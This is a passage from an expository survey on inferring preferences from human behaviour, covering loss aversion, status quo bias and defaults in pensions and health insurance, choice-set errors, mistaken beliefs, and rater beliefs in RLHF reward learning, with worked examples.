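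But coherent risk metrics have no reference point. Someone who uses this one values the salesperson's scheme at 1,150/3 + 2 × 900/3 = $983, so they always prefer the certain $1,000, even when the bonus comes as a surprise. A loss-averse person takes the scheme in that case. An observer who sees choices among pure gains as well as mixed bets can therefore distinguish loss aversion from this risk metric.

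Other models use prospect theory itself. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) infers the rewards of people who follow cumulative prospect theory and reason to a limited depth about what others will do, for example when two people leave a room by different doors without colliding. It sets the reference point to zero rather than inferring it. Minae Kwon and colleagues (2020) gave robots a prospect-theory model of their human partners. In their user studies, this model predicted risky choices better than one with only random error and made the collaboration safer and more efficient. Predicting a partner's caution can help a robot whether that caution comes from λ or from the partner's rewards.

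An observer needs the right kind of data to separate the two. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* finds that behaviour in a single environment only partly identifies a person's attitude to risk. *Theory as data compression* (2026) shows that the range of choices a version of prospect theory can fit depends on which gambles an experimenter offers, so an unbalanced set can favour one version over another. At the extreme, a set containing only gains provides no information about λ.

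Behaviour that looks loss-averse may also have nothing to do with how the person feels about losses. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) studies perfectly rational simulated agents whose rewards are proportional to their gains and losses, but who can fall into a state of ruin. A step down brings them closer to ruin, so it costs them more than an equal step up gains them. When the steps have the same size, the paper's formula for this ratio, far from ruin, reduces to

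λ = 1/z, where γ · (pz + (1 − p)/z) = 1 and z is below 1

Here p is the chance of a step up. With p = 0.6 and γ = 0.95, λ is about 1.8, close to the average in Brown and colleagues' data. The same agents start to gamble near ruin when their resources tend to shrink instead of grow. An observer who treated loss aversion as a bias and corrected for it would advise someone one missed payment from eviction to take bets they are right to refuse.

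*Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024), by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, introduced KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which uses prospect theory to train language models. KTO learns from single answers that people have marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need comparisons between two answers. It scores each answer by how much more likely the model has become to give it since training began. It then compares the score with a reference point based on how far the model has shifted overall, and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve that resembles the value function. Good and bad answers have separate weights, which play the role of λ.

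Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed a leading method that learns from comparisons. This is evidence that a curve of this shape works well as a training objective, but we can learn little from it about whether annotators are loss-averse when they judge answers. Developers choose the two weights, for example to compensate for having more good answers than bad ones, so KTO doesn't estimate anyone's λ. It also doesn't remove loss aversion from the data. To recover a person's true rewards, an observer would have to invert the value function and divide each felt loss by λ. KTO instead trains the model to do well on the curve itself.

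## Status quo bias: when doing nothing is read as a choice

Loss aversion is one reason people keep what they already have, but inaction has other causes. An employee who is still in last year's health plan may like it, may dread the paperwork of switching, or may never have opened the letter about the alternatives. The insurer's records look the same in all three cases, so an observer who treats inaction as a choice will conclude each time that the employee prefers the old plan.

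The default is whatever a person gets by doing nothing. Someone has a status quo bias if they are more likely to end up with an option because it is the default or their current arrangement:

P(A | A is the default) > P(A | no default) > P(A | B is the default)

Someone whose tastes and options haven't changed has good reason to repeat a choice, so persistence alone doesn't show status quo bias. The definition requires comparing people who face the same options with different defaults.

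### Why people stay put

Four causes account for much of the effect, and they differ in whether they reflect something the person wants.

| Cause | Is it a real preference? | What would weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Switching costs, such as forms or a new doctor | Yes, the person wants to avoid them | Someone else doing the work |
| Inattention | No, the person hasn't compared the options | Having to make an active choice |
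| Taking the default as advice | No, it is a belief about which option is better | Learning that a lottery set the default |
| Loss aversion | Disputed | Choosing before having either option |

Even a real preference can mislead the observer here. Suppose plan A is 1 unit better for someone than plan B, but the effort of switching from B to A would make them 2 units worse off. They are right to stay with B, but an observer who ignores the effort of switching will conclude that they prefer plan B itself. An assistant that could effortlessly do the paperwork for them should move them to A, but if it had learned from their behaviour that B is better, it would leave them on B.

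The line between a switching cost and inattention isn't sharp either. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, point out that if comparing options takes a lot of work, it can be rational to compare them once and keep the same choice until something important changes. This is a good reason to always buy the same toothpaste, but a weaker reason to stick with a choice when thousands of dollars a year are at stake.

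### What an observer infers from a default

The Boltzmann model has no term for the default, so an observer who uses it has to count whatever keeps people with the default as extra value of that option. We call this extra value the default bonus.

Suppose a person values A 1 unit above B, but B is the default and gains a bonus of 2. With β = 1, the probability that they choose A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 2))) = 27%

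The observer runs the model backwards and gets ln(0.27/0.73) = −1, so B seems better by 1 unit. If A had been the default, the person would have chosen it 95% of the time, and the observer would have inferred that A was better by 3 units.

The observer infers the wrong preference whenever B is the default and its bonus is larger than the true gap. An assistant that then always picks B gives the person nothing, while a coin toss would give them half a unit on average, so the error is catastrophic in the sense used here. If the gap is larger, the observer ranks the two options correctly and misjudges only the size of the gap.

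Now suppose a coin toss decides which option is the default. The person chooses A 27% of the time when B is the default and 95% of the time when A is. Overall they choose A 61% of the time, so the observer infers that A is better by ln(0.61/0.39) = 0.45. The direction is right, but the inferred gap is less than half the true one.

In this two-option model, randomising always preserves the direction. Write d for the true gap r(A) − r(B), m for the bonus and σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The overall share choosing A is then

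½σ(d + m) + ½σ(d − m)

Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), we can replace σ(d − m) with 1 − σ(m − d). The share choosing A therefore differs from one half by

½[σ(d + m) − σ(m − d)]

Since σ is increasing, this is positive exactly when d + m > m − d, or equivalently when d is positive. If d is negative, the same argument puts the share below one half. Both results hold whatever the size of m, and changing β only rescales d and m together.

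A large bonus still makes the preference hard to detect. With m = 5, the person in the example chooses A 50.8% of the time, and an observer who pools the choices needs roughly 16,000 of them to distinguish this from an even split.

The proof also assumes that the bonus is equally large for both options. If leaving B takes a form and a phone call but leaving A takes one click, B might gain 4 units as the default and A only 1. Under random assignment, the person then chooses A 46% of the time, and the observer again gets the direction of the preference wrong. The two defaults also have to be about equally common. With a bonus of 2 on both sides, A has to be the default on at least 34% of occasions for the person to choose it more often than B overall.

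An observer who records which option was the default can estimate both the true gap between A and B and the bonus an option gets from being the default. The log-odds of choosing A are 3 when A is the default and −1 when B is. Their average is 1, the true gap, and half their difference is 2, the bonus. This works even if A is the default on only one occasion in twenty, with enough of those occasions to estimate how often A is chosen.

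### How large the bonus is

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, some students inherited money and chose how to invest it. Others inherited a portfolio already invested mostly in one of the options, and were told that the cost of changing it was insignificant. With four options to choose from, 32% of the students who inherited money chose municipal bonds. Among those who inherited a portfolio, the share was 47% when it was already mostly in those bonds and 21% when it was mostly in another option.

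Across all the questions, if half of the students would choose an option from a neutral list, about 59% chose it when it was the status quo and 41% when it was the alternative. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, this is a bonus of only 0.34 for the status quo, so it would reverse only fairly weak preferences. The effect also appeared in questions with no obvious gains or losses, such as choosing a car's colour, so loss aversion can't be the whole explanation. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected a larger effect in real life, where people have often lived with an arrangement for years and may not notice that they have a choice.

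A later meta-analysis, *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), found a larger average effect of 0.68 standard deviations across 58 studies with 73,675 participants. If people like two options equally, an effect of this size means about 63% choose an option when it is the default and 37% when the other one is, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.55 for the default.

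An observer can't subtract 0.55 from every default, though. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that the effects in this collection ranged from −0.5 to 2 and that over 90% of the variation remained unexplained. Where the effect was negative, people chose an option less often when it was the default.

Selective publication may also have inflated the average. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a broader collection of studies on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but not the options themselves. The corrected average was 0.04. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to presenting this average as the key finding. This average is also a poor guide to defaults because it mixes them with many other kinds of nudge.

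### Pension defaults, at first and later

The best-known field evidence is Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's 2001 study of a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Among those hired after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, who had to sign up. If we treat the workforce as a single Boltzmann chooser, the log-odds of taking part are 1.8 after the change and roughly 0 before it, which gives a bonus of 0.9. An observer who saw only the earlier employees would infer that people hardly care whether they save for retirement, while one who saw only the later employees would infer a clear preference for saving.

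Many of the later employees also kept the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

The effect on accumulated savings is much smaller. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early studies encouraged, suggests the policies raise saving by an average of 2.6% of income. After accounting for what happened later, Choi and colleagues put the figure at 0.6%.

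Part of the difference between employees who were enrolled automatically and those who weren't disappears because the second group signs up later and raises its contributions faster. Many employees also opt out of automatic increases. In 21 plans that had them, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third. Others leave the firm before they are entitled to all of the employer's contributions, and departing employees withdraw 42% of their pension balances in cash.

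An observer can therefore infer little about what someone wants from inaction in the first months, and more from the choices people make over several years. The withdrawals remain ambiguous. People may never have wanted these savings, but Choi and colleagues cite a model in which present bias both keeps people in the default and leads them to spend the money when they change jobs.

Work by Taha Choukhmane makes the initial inertia look less like a mistake. In his model, a switching cost of $250 is enough to explain why new employees don't join a plan on their own and don't leave one that enrolled them. Joining early gains them little, because they come to own the employer's contributions only gradually and many soon change jobs. If this is right, the default bonus is a modest sum that changes behaviour a great deal because the options differ so little at that stage. The observer then gets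 the direction of the preference wrong when the person has least to lose from the error.

### Inertia that looks like fear of risk

In health insurance, people can lose more by keeping their old plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied the plan choices of Harvard University employees in 1986, when the university offered several plans that hadn't existed a few years earlier. New employees had no plan to keep, so they served as the neutral comparison. Among people aged 42 to 51, 23% of new enrollees chose the old Blue Cross plan, but 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in it. In most years, fewer than 4% of employees changed plans.

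Some of this may be a real preference for keeping the same doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its plan that also let members choose their physician, 466 people switched from the standard plan within a year. Familiarity could also explain the switching, since the new version was easy to compare with the old one.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also show why a control group is needed. Only 28% of the participants surveyed in a national pension scheme for teachers had ever changed how they split their contributions between bonds and shares. But new participants of the same age mostly chose similar splits, so the low rate of switching was little evidence of bias.

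Benjamin Handel made the same kind of comparison at a large firm that had changed its insurance options and prices. His summary of the research, LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), describes two groups of about 1,500 employees with almost identical demographics. One group joined in the year premiums rose, and the other had joined a year earlier. The newest employees were much less likely to choose the comprehensive plan, which had become more expensive but was already the default for many of the others. Using a model that also included health risks and risk aversion, Handel estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

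An observer who ignores inertia has to explain this money some other way, most obviously by supposing that the employees were afraid of large medical bills. Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for Humans*, note that economists typically estimate people's attitudes to risk from their choice of plan, assuming that lasting differences between people with the same health risks come mainly from those attitudes. Poor information and the expected hassle of a plan can also affect the choice. An assistant that learned its user's attitude to risk this way might mistake a failure to fill in forms for caution, and then buy too much car insurance and keep the user's savings out of shares.

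A person's attitude to risk cannot explain why they chose a dominated option, one that leaves them worse off than another option whether they stay healthy or fall ill. Liu and Zou (2026), in *Little Learning, Large Inertia*, looked for such choices in Switzerland's compulsory health insurance. Benefits are standardised, and people choose a deductible, the amount they pay themselves before the insurer pays. New enrollees must make an active choice, while existing enrollees can keep their previous plan by doing nothing. Existing enrollees were 14 percentage points more likely than new ones to have a dominated deductible.

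Even if we correct for status quo bias when inferring each person's preferences, acting on those preferences may not benefit everyone. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, found that reducing inertia improved individual choices but substantially worsened adverse selection. When healthy people leave a comprehensive plan, those who stay cost more to insure on average, so premiums rise and more healthy people leave.

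### When a system learns from its own defaults

A system that sets defaults and also learns preferences from behaviour can keep inferring that a person prefers whichever option it arbitrarily made the default. Suppose an app starts with B as the default for the person who values A 1 unit more. The person leaves B in place 73% of the time. The app treats each of these occasions as approval, infers that B is better by 1 unit, and so keeps B as the default. The same thing happens the next month. More data make the estimate more precise, but A's estimated advantage over B settles at −1 when the true value is +1.

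A copy of the app that started with A would infer that A is better by 3 units and keep A. Both copies would predict this person's behaviour correctly, so checking their predictions would not reveal a problem.

The error can also grow. Liu and Zou find that older people's greater inertia in the Swiss market comes from their years of exposure to a default rather than their age. If exposure raises the default bonus from 2 to 3, the app's estimate of B's advantage grows from 1 unit to 2. To the app's developers, the user would seem to be growing more satisfied.

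Occasionally offering A as the default breaks the loop, but only if the app separates the choices made under each default. If A is the default one time in ten, the person chooses it 34% of the time overall, so an app that pools all the choices still ranks B higher. An app that compares the log-odds under each default recovers the true gap from the same data. The app could also ask for an active choice with no default, which takes the user some effort each time.

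### Options the person never considered

An inattentive person fails to compare all the options, so a fixed bonus may be the wrong way to model their mistake. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger pack infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

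The choice set is the list of options a person chooses from, and here the robot is wrong about the shopper's. This mistake can reverse the inference. Suppose an employee knows of two pension funds, with yearly fees of 1.5% and 1.2%, and picks the cheaper one. An observer who thinks the employee chose among funds with fees of 1.2%, 0.5% and 0.1% will believe they picked the most expensive, and may infer that they prefer higher fees.

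Suppose the observer considers only two possibilities, that each percentage point of fees is worth −2 units to the employee or +2. With β = 1 and the wrong list, this one choice makes it about ten times as likely that the employee likes fees as that they dislike them. With the right list, disliking fees is 1.8 times as likely as liking them. If the observer adds the fund charging 1.5% to the wrong list, the evidence still favours liking fees, but the ratio falls from ten to under five, because the observer now knows the employee passed up a fund with higher fees.

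Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grid worlds where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. A simulated person showed the robot the best route on their own list, but the robot inferred the reward as if the person had chosen from a different list. The researchers then compared its performance with that of a robot that used the right list. A negative loss means the robot with the wrong list did better.

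| Is the person's list missing the best route? | How the robot's list differs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No | Leaves out some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| No | Adds routes the person didn't consider | −0.04 |
| No | Does both | −0.001 |
| Yes | Adds routes the person didn't consider | 0.23 |
| Yes | Does both | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the mistake usually made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In that row, the robot's list can include better routes but leave out every worse one, as in the example with the funds. When that happens, the robot concludes that the person was trying to do as badly as possible.

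The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain, provided the person would pick the same route from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely. With defaults, they are probably not equally likely, because an observer will more often overestimate than underestimate how many alternatives someone looked at.

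Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because a long list is less likely to leave out the worse options that the person rejected. But this only helps if the person compared at least two options. Someone who never opened the insurer's letter has only the default on their list. They would end up with that plan whatever they wanted, so their behaviour contains no information about its value. If the default is the worst plan on offer, an observer with the full list will infer the reverse of the truth, as in the last row.

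The random lists in these experiments don't show how often this happens with real people. In one further test, the researchers gave the simulated person a more natural blind spot by having it consider only routes that ended at the goal. The robot inferred the reward badly and lost 0.67.

### Learning from people who ignore the default

Economists have looked for ways to infer preferences without first explaining why people keep the default. In a 2020 paper on framing effects, Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck rely on consistent choosers, people who would choose the same option whatever the default.

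Researchers can estimate how many people would make the same choice under either default without observing anyone under both. In the company Madrian and Shea studied, 49% of employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 14% opted out when the company enrolled them automatically. If automatic enrolment never discourages anyone from joining, the first group would have joined and the second stayed out under either default. Together they make up 63% of employees, and 78% of them (49/63) prefer to take part. The other 37% follow the default, so their choices don't show what they want.

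This calculation depends on four assumptions. First, the two groups of employees are alike apart from the default, which random assignment would guarantee but a comparison of successive years doesn't. Second, nobody rejects an option because it is the default, although some studies have found that fewer people chose an option when it was the default. Third, the default doesn't change how good the options are. Fourth, people who would choose the same option under either default want that option. This last assumption fails if they share some other error, such as a mistaken belief about how much they will need in retirement.

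The calculation also describes only the consistent choosers. The share of the whole company that wants to take part could be anywhere from 49%, if none of the others do, to 86%, if all of them do. To narrow this range, Goldin and Reck consider further assumptions. One is that people with the same observed characteristics have the same preferences on average, whether or not they choose consistently.

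How well this works depends on the cause of the bias. In the earlier example, the person values A 1 unit more than B but chooses it only 27% of the time when B is the default. A default bonus of 2 would produce this figure, but so would inattention, if the person noticed the choice only 37% of the time and otherwise got the default.

| | Default bonus of 2 | Inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A when B is the default | 27% | 27% |
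| Chooses A when A is the default | 95% | 90% |
| Gap inferred by averaging the log-odds | 1 | 0.6 |
| Gap inferred from consistent choices | 1.7 | 1 |

Under inattention, the choices that stay the same when the default changes give the right answer, because whether the person notices the choice is unrelated to what they want. If the default instead gets a bonus, these consistent choices exaggerate the average preference, because they come from moments when the person felt strongly. Averaging the log-odds across defaults is exact for the bonus and too low for inattention. Both methods get the direction of the preference right in this example, but an observer who needs its size has to know whether inattention or a bonus causes the bias.

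### Bounds on what a default is worth

Douglas Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov (2015) ask how much changing a pension default helps or harms employees. They build on Bernheim and Rangel's cautious standard. When a person's choices conflict, the method puts a monetary value on the change from each point of view that counts, and gives the lowest and highest values.

Suppose a new default takes $40 out of a worker's pay today and brings $100 later, including the employer's contribution. The worker has a present-bias factor of b = 0.75 and a γ close to 1. Deciding today, they value the change at 75 − 40 = $35. Deciding in advance, they value it at 100 − 40 = $60. Both figures are positive, so the new default helps this worker whichever point of view is right. If it takes $80 out of today's pay, the values range from −$5 to $20, and this method can't determine whether the default helps.

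The bounds still depend on a model of human behavior. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov consider several explanations of why employees keep the default, including the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring. The best default, the size of its effect and the width of the range all depend on the explanation and on which choices the analyst accepts as evidence of what is good for the worker. Counting only decisions made in advance reduces the second range to a gain of $20, but this assumes that the worker who objects to losing $80 today is making a mistake.

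## Mistaken beliefs: optimism, overconfidence and inexperience

Some workers save too little because they underestimate how much they will need in retirement, though they may weigh their options sensibly. An observer who assumes that they know how much they will need can explain their low saving only by their preferences, and will conclude that they care little about old age.

### The icy short cut

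Suppose someone can walk home by a safe route, worth 6 units, or by an icy short cut. Getting through the short cut is worth 10 units and a fall costs 50. The person believes that the risk of falling is 5%, so the short cut seems to be worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7

and they take it. An observer knows that the real risk is 30% and that getting through is worth 10, but doesn't know the cost of a fall, c. If the person also knew the risk, the short cut would make sense only if

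0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × c ≥ 6

so the observer concludes that a fall costs at most 3.3 units. A machine acting on this estimate takes the short cut too. Its true value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, while a coin toss between the routes would give −1 on average, so the error is catastrophic in the sense used here.

Allowing for random error makes the estimate worse. With β = 1, the person takes the short cut 73% of the time, and the observer infers that the person doesn't mind falling. An observer who already knew how much the person minds falling would instead misjudge the value of getting through as 31 units.

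Unfounded pessimism does less damage in this example. If the real risk is 5% and the person believes it is 30%, they keep to the safe route, and the observer infers that a fall does at least 70 units of harm. A machine that relied on this estimate would also keep to the safe route, leaving the person 1 unit worse off per walk instead of 14.

To avoid these mistakes, the machine has to use the person's beliefs to work out what they want, and the facts to decide what to do. With a believed risk of 5%, the 73% share implies that a fall carries a penalty of 50. At the real risk of 30%, that penalty makes the safe route better.

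Sometimes the observing machine is wrong about the risk. If the risk is really 5% but the machine thinks it is 30%, it again infers that the penalty for a fall is at most 3.3. On the same path, its two errors cancel. It combines too low a penalty with too high a risk and takes the short cut, which is now the right choice. On another path, where it knows the risk correctly, nothing offsets the low penalty. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar error in learning from comparisons. A wrong model of how the world changes gives the system wrong beliefs about what it can't see. It then misdescribes the behaviour that people compared, and so misjudges which features they care about.

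### Kinds of mistaken belief

Ignorance is the lack of a fact, and it can push a choice in any direction. In one of the scenes by Evans and colleagues, a walker heads for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. The walker is ignorant but not biased. Three biases, by contrast, produce false beliefs that err in a predictable direction.

Optimism bias is the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes. *Human irrationality* models it by changing the probabilities the person plans with:

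P_ω(s′) ∝ P(s′) · exp(ω · value of s′)

The value of s′ includes the reward for getting there and the discounted value of what follows. The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The person's beliefs are accurate when ω = 0 and pessimistic when ω is negative.

The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's influence over random events. In the same paper, the formula is

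P_n(s′) ∝ P(s′)ⁿ

When n = 1, the person's beliefs are accurate. As n grows, they become certain that the most likely outcome will happen, and as n approaches 0, they treat all possible outcomes as equally likely.

On the icy path, optimism (ω = 0.035) and the illusion of control (n = 3.5) both turn a real risk of 30% into a believed risk of 5%, so an observer can't tell the two biases apart. The observer can tell them apart on a worse path, where the real risk is 60%. The optimist believes the risk is 16%, but the person with the illusion of control believes it is about 80%, because falling is now the most likely outcome.

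Optimism causes a further problem because the person's beliefs depend on what they want. A second optimist with the same ω, for whom a fall has a reward of −4.7 instead of −50, would put the risk at 20% instead of 5% and still value the short cut at 7. Even an observer who knows ω exactly can't tell these two people apart on this path, although the first minds falling about ten times as much. This may also be why Ghosal and colleagues found that no single β suited an optimist across different reward functions.

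Optimism can also make behaviour more informative to an observer who knows about it. In one grid world in *Human irrationality*, a rational person standing near a hole moves away from it regardless of which of two rewards is larger. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, and so reveals which reward is larger. In the paper's random problems, a strong optimism bias gave the most accurate inferences of any bias tested.

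The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, even when similar tasks have overrun before. Suppose a freelancer dislikes each hour of work as much as losing 2 units of pay, and accepts a job that pays 10 because they expect it to take four hours. It takes eight, so they end up 6 units worse off instead of 2 better off. An observer who knows how long such jobs take concludes that the freelancer dislikes an hour of work no more than losing 1.25 units, and an assistant that relied on this would accept more jobs like it. If the freelancer underestimates every job by half, the observer still correctly ranks jobs that pay the same, because the shorter one remains better, but the assistant goes wrong when it has to weigh time against money.

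The planning fallacy can also resemble present bias. A student who starts an essay the night before may have expected it to take one evening, or may have known it would take three and put it off anyway. Showing the student how long their last five essays took should change the behaviour in the first case but not the second.

False beliefs matter most when someone uses the inferred preferences to predict choices under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Danish car buyers that researchers estimated under high taxes on new cars. The researchers then used the model to work out how people would fare with lower car taxes and higher fuel taxes. If buyers underestimated how much they would spend on fuel, researchers who assumed that buyers knew would mistake this error for a preference for cars that use a lot of fuel.

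### Why any error about the world can be too large

In the icy example, a slightly false belief causes a slight error in the inferred preference. If the person thinks the risk of falling is 29% when it is really 30%, an observer with enough data infers a penalty of 48 for a fall instead of 50. This fits Hong and colleagues' bound, which grows in proportion to the error in the person's beliefs.

Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 5) that the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards isn't guaranteed to stay below 0.5 if the observer's transition function τ differs at all from the one the person plans with, even if only in the effects of one action in one situation. Like their theorem about a wrong discount factor, this one applies to both the Boltzmann model and the assumption of perfect choice.

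The problem arises because redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes doesn't affect behaviour as long as the average reward stays the same. But a redistribution that preserves the average under one set of probabilities changes it under another. Two people might both believe, for example, that the risk on the icy path is 5%.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Getting through | 10 | 5 |
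| Falling | −50 | 45 |
| Value of the short cut at the believed risk of 5% | 7 | 7 |
| Value of the short cut at the real risk of 30% | −8 | 17 |

They behave identically, but the first should avoid the short cut and the second should take it.

This can happen even when beliefs are much closer to the truth. If someone thinks the risk of falling is 29%, lowering the value of getting through by 1,000 units and raising the value of falling by 2,448 leaves their estimate of the short cut's average value the same. At the real risk of 30%, the same change makes the short cut 34 units better. With large enough changes, two people who act alike can want nearly opposite things in the real world, one to take the misjudged action as often as possible and the other as rarely as possible. No single inference about their preferences can then be close to the truth for both.

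Skalse and Abate also give an example with a grid whose edges wrap around. On a slippery floor, someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed for movements to the left. On the slippery floor, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right. On a firm floor, where every move succeeds, someone with the first reward function wants to go right and someone with the second wants to go left. An observer who sees only people who believe the floor is slippery can't tell which of the two reward functions they have.

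These reward functions are strange too, and again the observer can gain a lot by ruling some of them out. Suppose the observer knows that the person believes the risk is 5%, and assumes only that nobody enjoys falling. The rewards that fit the person's behaviour then give the short cut a real value of at most 5.2, below the safe route's 6 units. The observer can give the right advice without knowing how bad a fall is, but only because they know what the person believes.

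### Working out what a person believes

An observer can treat beliefs as a second unknown, as Evans and colleagues did in their restaurant scenes. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives the general formula for inferring goals and beliefs together. The formula weights each combination of goals and beliefs by how well it explains the person's actions.

Suppose the observer thinks that the penalty for a fall is either 50 units or 3, that the person believes the risk of falling is either 5% or 30%, and that all four combinations are equally likely. With β = 1, after seeing the person take the short cut once, the observer assigns a 33% probability to the 50-unit penalty. An observer who was sure that the person knew the real risk would assign it a probability of less than one in 600,000.

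More walks along the same path don't settle the matter if the cost of a fall can take any value. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and minds falling by 50 units takes the short cut 73% of the time, and so does someone who puts it at 30% and doesn't mind falling at all. The observer needs a choice in which one of the unknowns is already known. For example, the person could choose between 6 units for certain and a bet that pays 10 if a stranger crosses safely. Nobody's dislike of falling affects this choice. Someone who puts the stranger's risk at 5% accepts 97% of the time, compared with 73% for someone who puts it at 30%. (People may be more optimistic about themselves than about strangers, so the bet would have to concern their own crossing to reveal overconfidence.)

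Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a method for tasks with many steps. They first watch a person do tasks with known rewards. For each set of beliefs the person might hold about the controls, they calculate how good each action would look to someone with those beliefs, and from that how likely the person's actions are under the Boltzmann model. They keep the beliefs that make those actions most likely, then use them in place of the real transition function to infer rewards in new tasks.

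One known task isn't enough to infer a person's beliefs, because the observer can explain any action by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. With several goals, the same beliefs have to explain actions aimed at different places. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people expect each action to have an effect that some available action really has, as when a player confuses the left and right keys. This made the inferred beliefs more accurate when people's actual beliefs were close to the truth.

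In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of people with badly wrong beliefs, but it recovered the rewards accurately when it used beliefs inferred from known tasks. Estimating rewards and beliefs together, without the known tasks, worked better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first.

The researchers then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, which Hong and colleagues also used. The players had nine known landing sites and often crashed. Their actions best fit the beliefs of someone playing a slower game. An assistant used these beliefs to work out where each player expected the craft to go next, then chose the controls that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out"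 rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs are useful, but weaker evidence that the players held them. Someone who knows exactly how fast the game runs but reacts slowly would also play as though it were slower. Reddy and colleagues also note that people who know the rules may still plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. The study tested helping players steer towards known goals, so only the simulation shows that the method improves reward inference. The models of belief were small, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks, and the method assumes that beliefs don't change.

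Later work uses data in which beliefs matter less. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), people compare short stretches of a robot's behaviour, scoring each by the rewards along it plus how promising its final position looks. Since the stretch shows what happened, a false belief can affect only how they judge the final position. In the paper's simulation, two people want a robot to reach the same goal, but only one believes that it can't move through walls. They make different choices, but the method recovers the same reward function from both.

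### When raters misjudge the system

People who compare a system's behaviour may also be wrong about what the system can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a quick road along a cliff or a slow road inland. Raters compare a clip of each route, and both clips end safely. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, and one who expects it to make mistakes prefers the inland road, even if both care equally about time and safety. A standard reward model treats their disagreement as a difference in preferences.

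Dandekar and colleagues keep the Boltzmann form but change what it compares. The rater scores each action by how much better it is than the system's usual behaviour, assuming that the system afterwards acts as the rater imagines. They then ask which beliefs produce the best trained system. In a simplified setting without noise, if the rater's estimate of an action's value is off by at most δ, the trained system loses at most

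δ / (1 − γ)

compared with training on the ideal beliefs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 can cost up to 10 units.

They also ran a simulation in a grid world with cliffs, in which the trained agent moved at random on a fixed share of steps. The simulated rater's assumption about that share could be right or wrong. The table gives the agent's average return.

| Random moves the rater expects | None in reality | 10% in reality | 30% in reality | 50% in reality |
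|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. In this table, underrating a perfect agent loses between 4.4 and 6.2 units, while overrating the weakest agent loses only 0.8 to 3.6. Dandekar and colleagues, however, stress the danger of overrating a weak agent, which then walks too close to the cliffs.

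To test whether real raters think about a system's abilities, the researchers showed one group a video of a car driving well, another a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Participants who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving, but the effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

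The analysis covered only 46 people per group, and only the answers they were extremely confident in. A crash video may also make people think about the dangers of driving in general, but participants who had seen it wrote more critical comments about the car's own skills.

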